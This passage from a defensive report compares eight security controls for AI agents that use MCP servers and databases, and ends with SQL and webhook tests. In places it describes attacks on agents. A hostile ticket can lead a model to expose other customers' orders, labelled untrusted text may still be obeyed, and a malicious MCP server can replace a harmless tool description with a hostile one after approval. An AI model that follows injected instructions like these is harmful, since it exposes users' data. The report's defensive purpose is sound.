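Bastion states that 48% of MCP servers recommend insecure practices, but its summary attributes this only to "recent research". The figure isn't much use without the sample or a definition of "insecure".

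The evidence on exposed secrets is firmer because they can be counted and tested. About 9% of the secrets that GitGuardian found in public MCP configuration files were valid, though this figure doesn't cover private files. There seem to be no comparable counts of how many agents use a restricted database role, verify webhooks or wait for approval before deleting something. For those controls, the observed evidence comes from individual products and failures.

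### Eight controls compared

In the table below, a control is baseline if a binding rule supports it, guidance recommends it and several major products apply it by default. It is becoming baseline if guidance recommends it and some products' defaults already apply it to agents. Otherwise it is still only advice. The fourth kind of evidence doesn't affect the rating, since companies can neglect a control that everyone expects of them.

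| Control | Binding rule | Guidance | Product default | Observed practice | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only database role | Least privilege under PCI DSS and DORA | Least privilege from the cyber agencies; a minimal role from AWS | GitHub's agents can't write directly; Supabase's and Microsoft's can | Hildebrand broke 18 of 19 "read-only" servers; no count of roles | Becoming baseline |
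| Parameterised queries | PCI DSS requires protection against injection | Long-established advice for SQL | Google's custom tools; Microsoft's server builds the SQL itself | No count for agents | Baseline |
| Row-level limits | General GDPR duty to limit access | Cyber agencies, by example; FlowHunt | Mostly optional for agents | No count | Advice |
| Signed webhooks | None specific | Integrity and freshness checks | Zendesk signs; n8n checks Slack's signatures | No count | Becoming baseline |
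| Labels on untrusted text | None specific | Cyber agencies, in general terms | OpenClaw and Supabase | mint.security found unlabelled text in OpenClaw | Becoming baseline |
| Encrypted credentials | PCI DSS, for authentication factors; Cyber Resilience Act from December 2027, for stored data | FlowHunt | n8n; Anthropic's and OpenAI's vaults | 2,117 valid secrets in public files | Baseline |
| Short-lived tokens | None specific | Cyber agencies, FlowHunt and MCP | Zendesk's OAuth tokens | 53% of Astrix's sample used long-lived secrets | Becoming baseline |
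| Approval for destructive actions | Human oversight under the EU AI Act, for high-risk uses | Cyber agencies and Akto | Many coding agents ask; unattended agents can't | No count | Advice for unattended agents |

Only two of the eight controls are baseline, and both are much older than AI agents. If the shop lost data because it had pasted a customer's text directly into an SQL query or left a password in a public file, it would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected it to do better. The PCI DSS rules bind only companies that handle card data, but they are also a guide to how a careful company treats other sensitive data.

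A read-only database role is close to being an expected control. It takes little work to set up, and a binding rule already supports it in some industries, but Supabase's and Microsoft's servers still let agents write by default. Guidance broadly supports short-lived tokens, but the surveys show little support for them. Many services still issue only long-lived keys, so a company may be unable to adopt short-lived tokens.

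The most common controls are not necessarily the most protective. Labels on untrusted text are spreading quickly because a product can add them without breaking anything, but the model may still follow instructions in the labeled text. Row-level limits would prevent a hostile ticket from exposing other customers' orders even if the model followed the ticket's instructions. These limits are still only recommended because someone has to decide which rows each run may see. The shop should implement them before it spends much time on labels.

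### Whether a checklist helps

A company can meet every item on such a list and still be insecure. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, by Obot, which sells MCP management software, gives the example of an audit that passed although nobody had asked whether the MCP server behind a coding agent had been vetted. OWASP maintains separate lists for different kinds of AI system, and the auditor had used one that didn't cover the server.

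The failures in the earlier sections support this objection. An auditor with a checklist could have approved all three systems, because the AWS Labs server had a read-only mode, Cline's triage job had limited permissions, and n8n encrypted its credentials.

Christodorescu and colleagues describe how hard it is to apply least privilege to agents, and the same difficulty affects audits. Nobody knows a general-purpose assistant's tasks in advance, so an audit that approves its permissions in January is weak evidence that they will suit a task it gets in June.

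The list also leaves out some risks. NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious MCP server presented a harmless tool description at installation and replaced it with a hostile one after its second use. None of the eight controls checks whether a tool has changed since approval. FlowHunt's list addresses this by requiring a signed, fixed version of each tool.

Many of the failures involved omissions that someone could have caught by asking a simple question, which is a reason to write better checklists. Asking PocketOS which environments each stored token could reach might have revealed the problem in an afternoon. A checklist item is also much harder to tick wrongly if it describes a test, as each of FlowHunt's does. To check for short-lived tokens, the tester waits for a valid token to expire and then makes a tool call, which the server should refuse.

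The shop can test its database role in the same way, by logging in to the main database as `support_agent` and trying to write:

```sql
BEGIN READ WRITE;
UPDATE agent_views.orders SET status = status WHERE false;
ROLLBACK;
```

PostgreSQL should return an error that the role lacks permission to update the view. The first line is necessary because the role's sessions start in read-only mode. Without it, PostgreSQL would reject the update for that reason, and the test would seem to pass even if somebody had granted the role write permission. `WHERE false` matches no rows, so the test changes no data even if the update is allowed.

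Two more tests cover the other boundaries. The shop can send a signed webhook twice and confirm that only one run starts. It can also send the proxy a request from a test run to reply to a different ticket, and confirm that the proxy rejects it. Once automated, these tests take little time, so the shop can repeat them whenever it changes a tool, a permission or the model.
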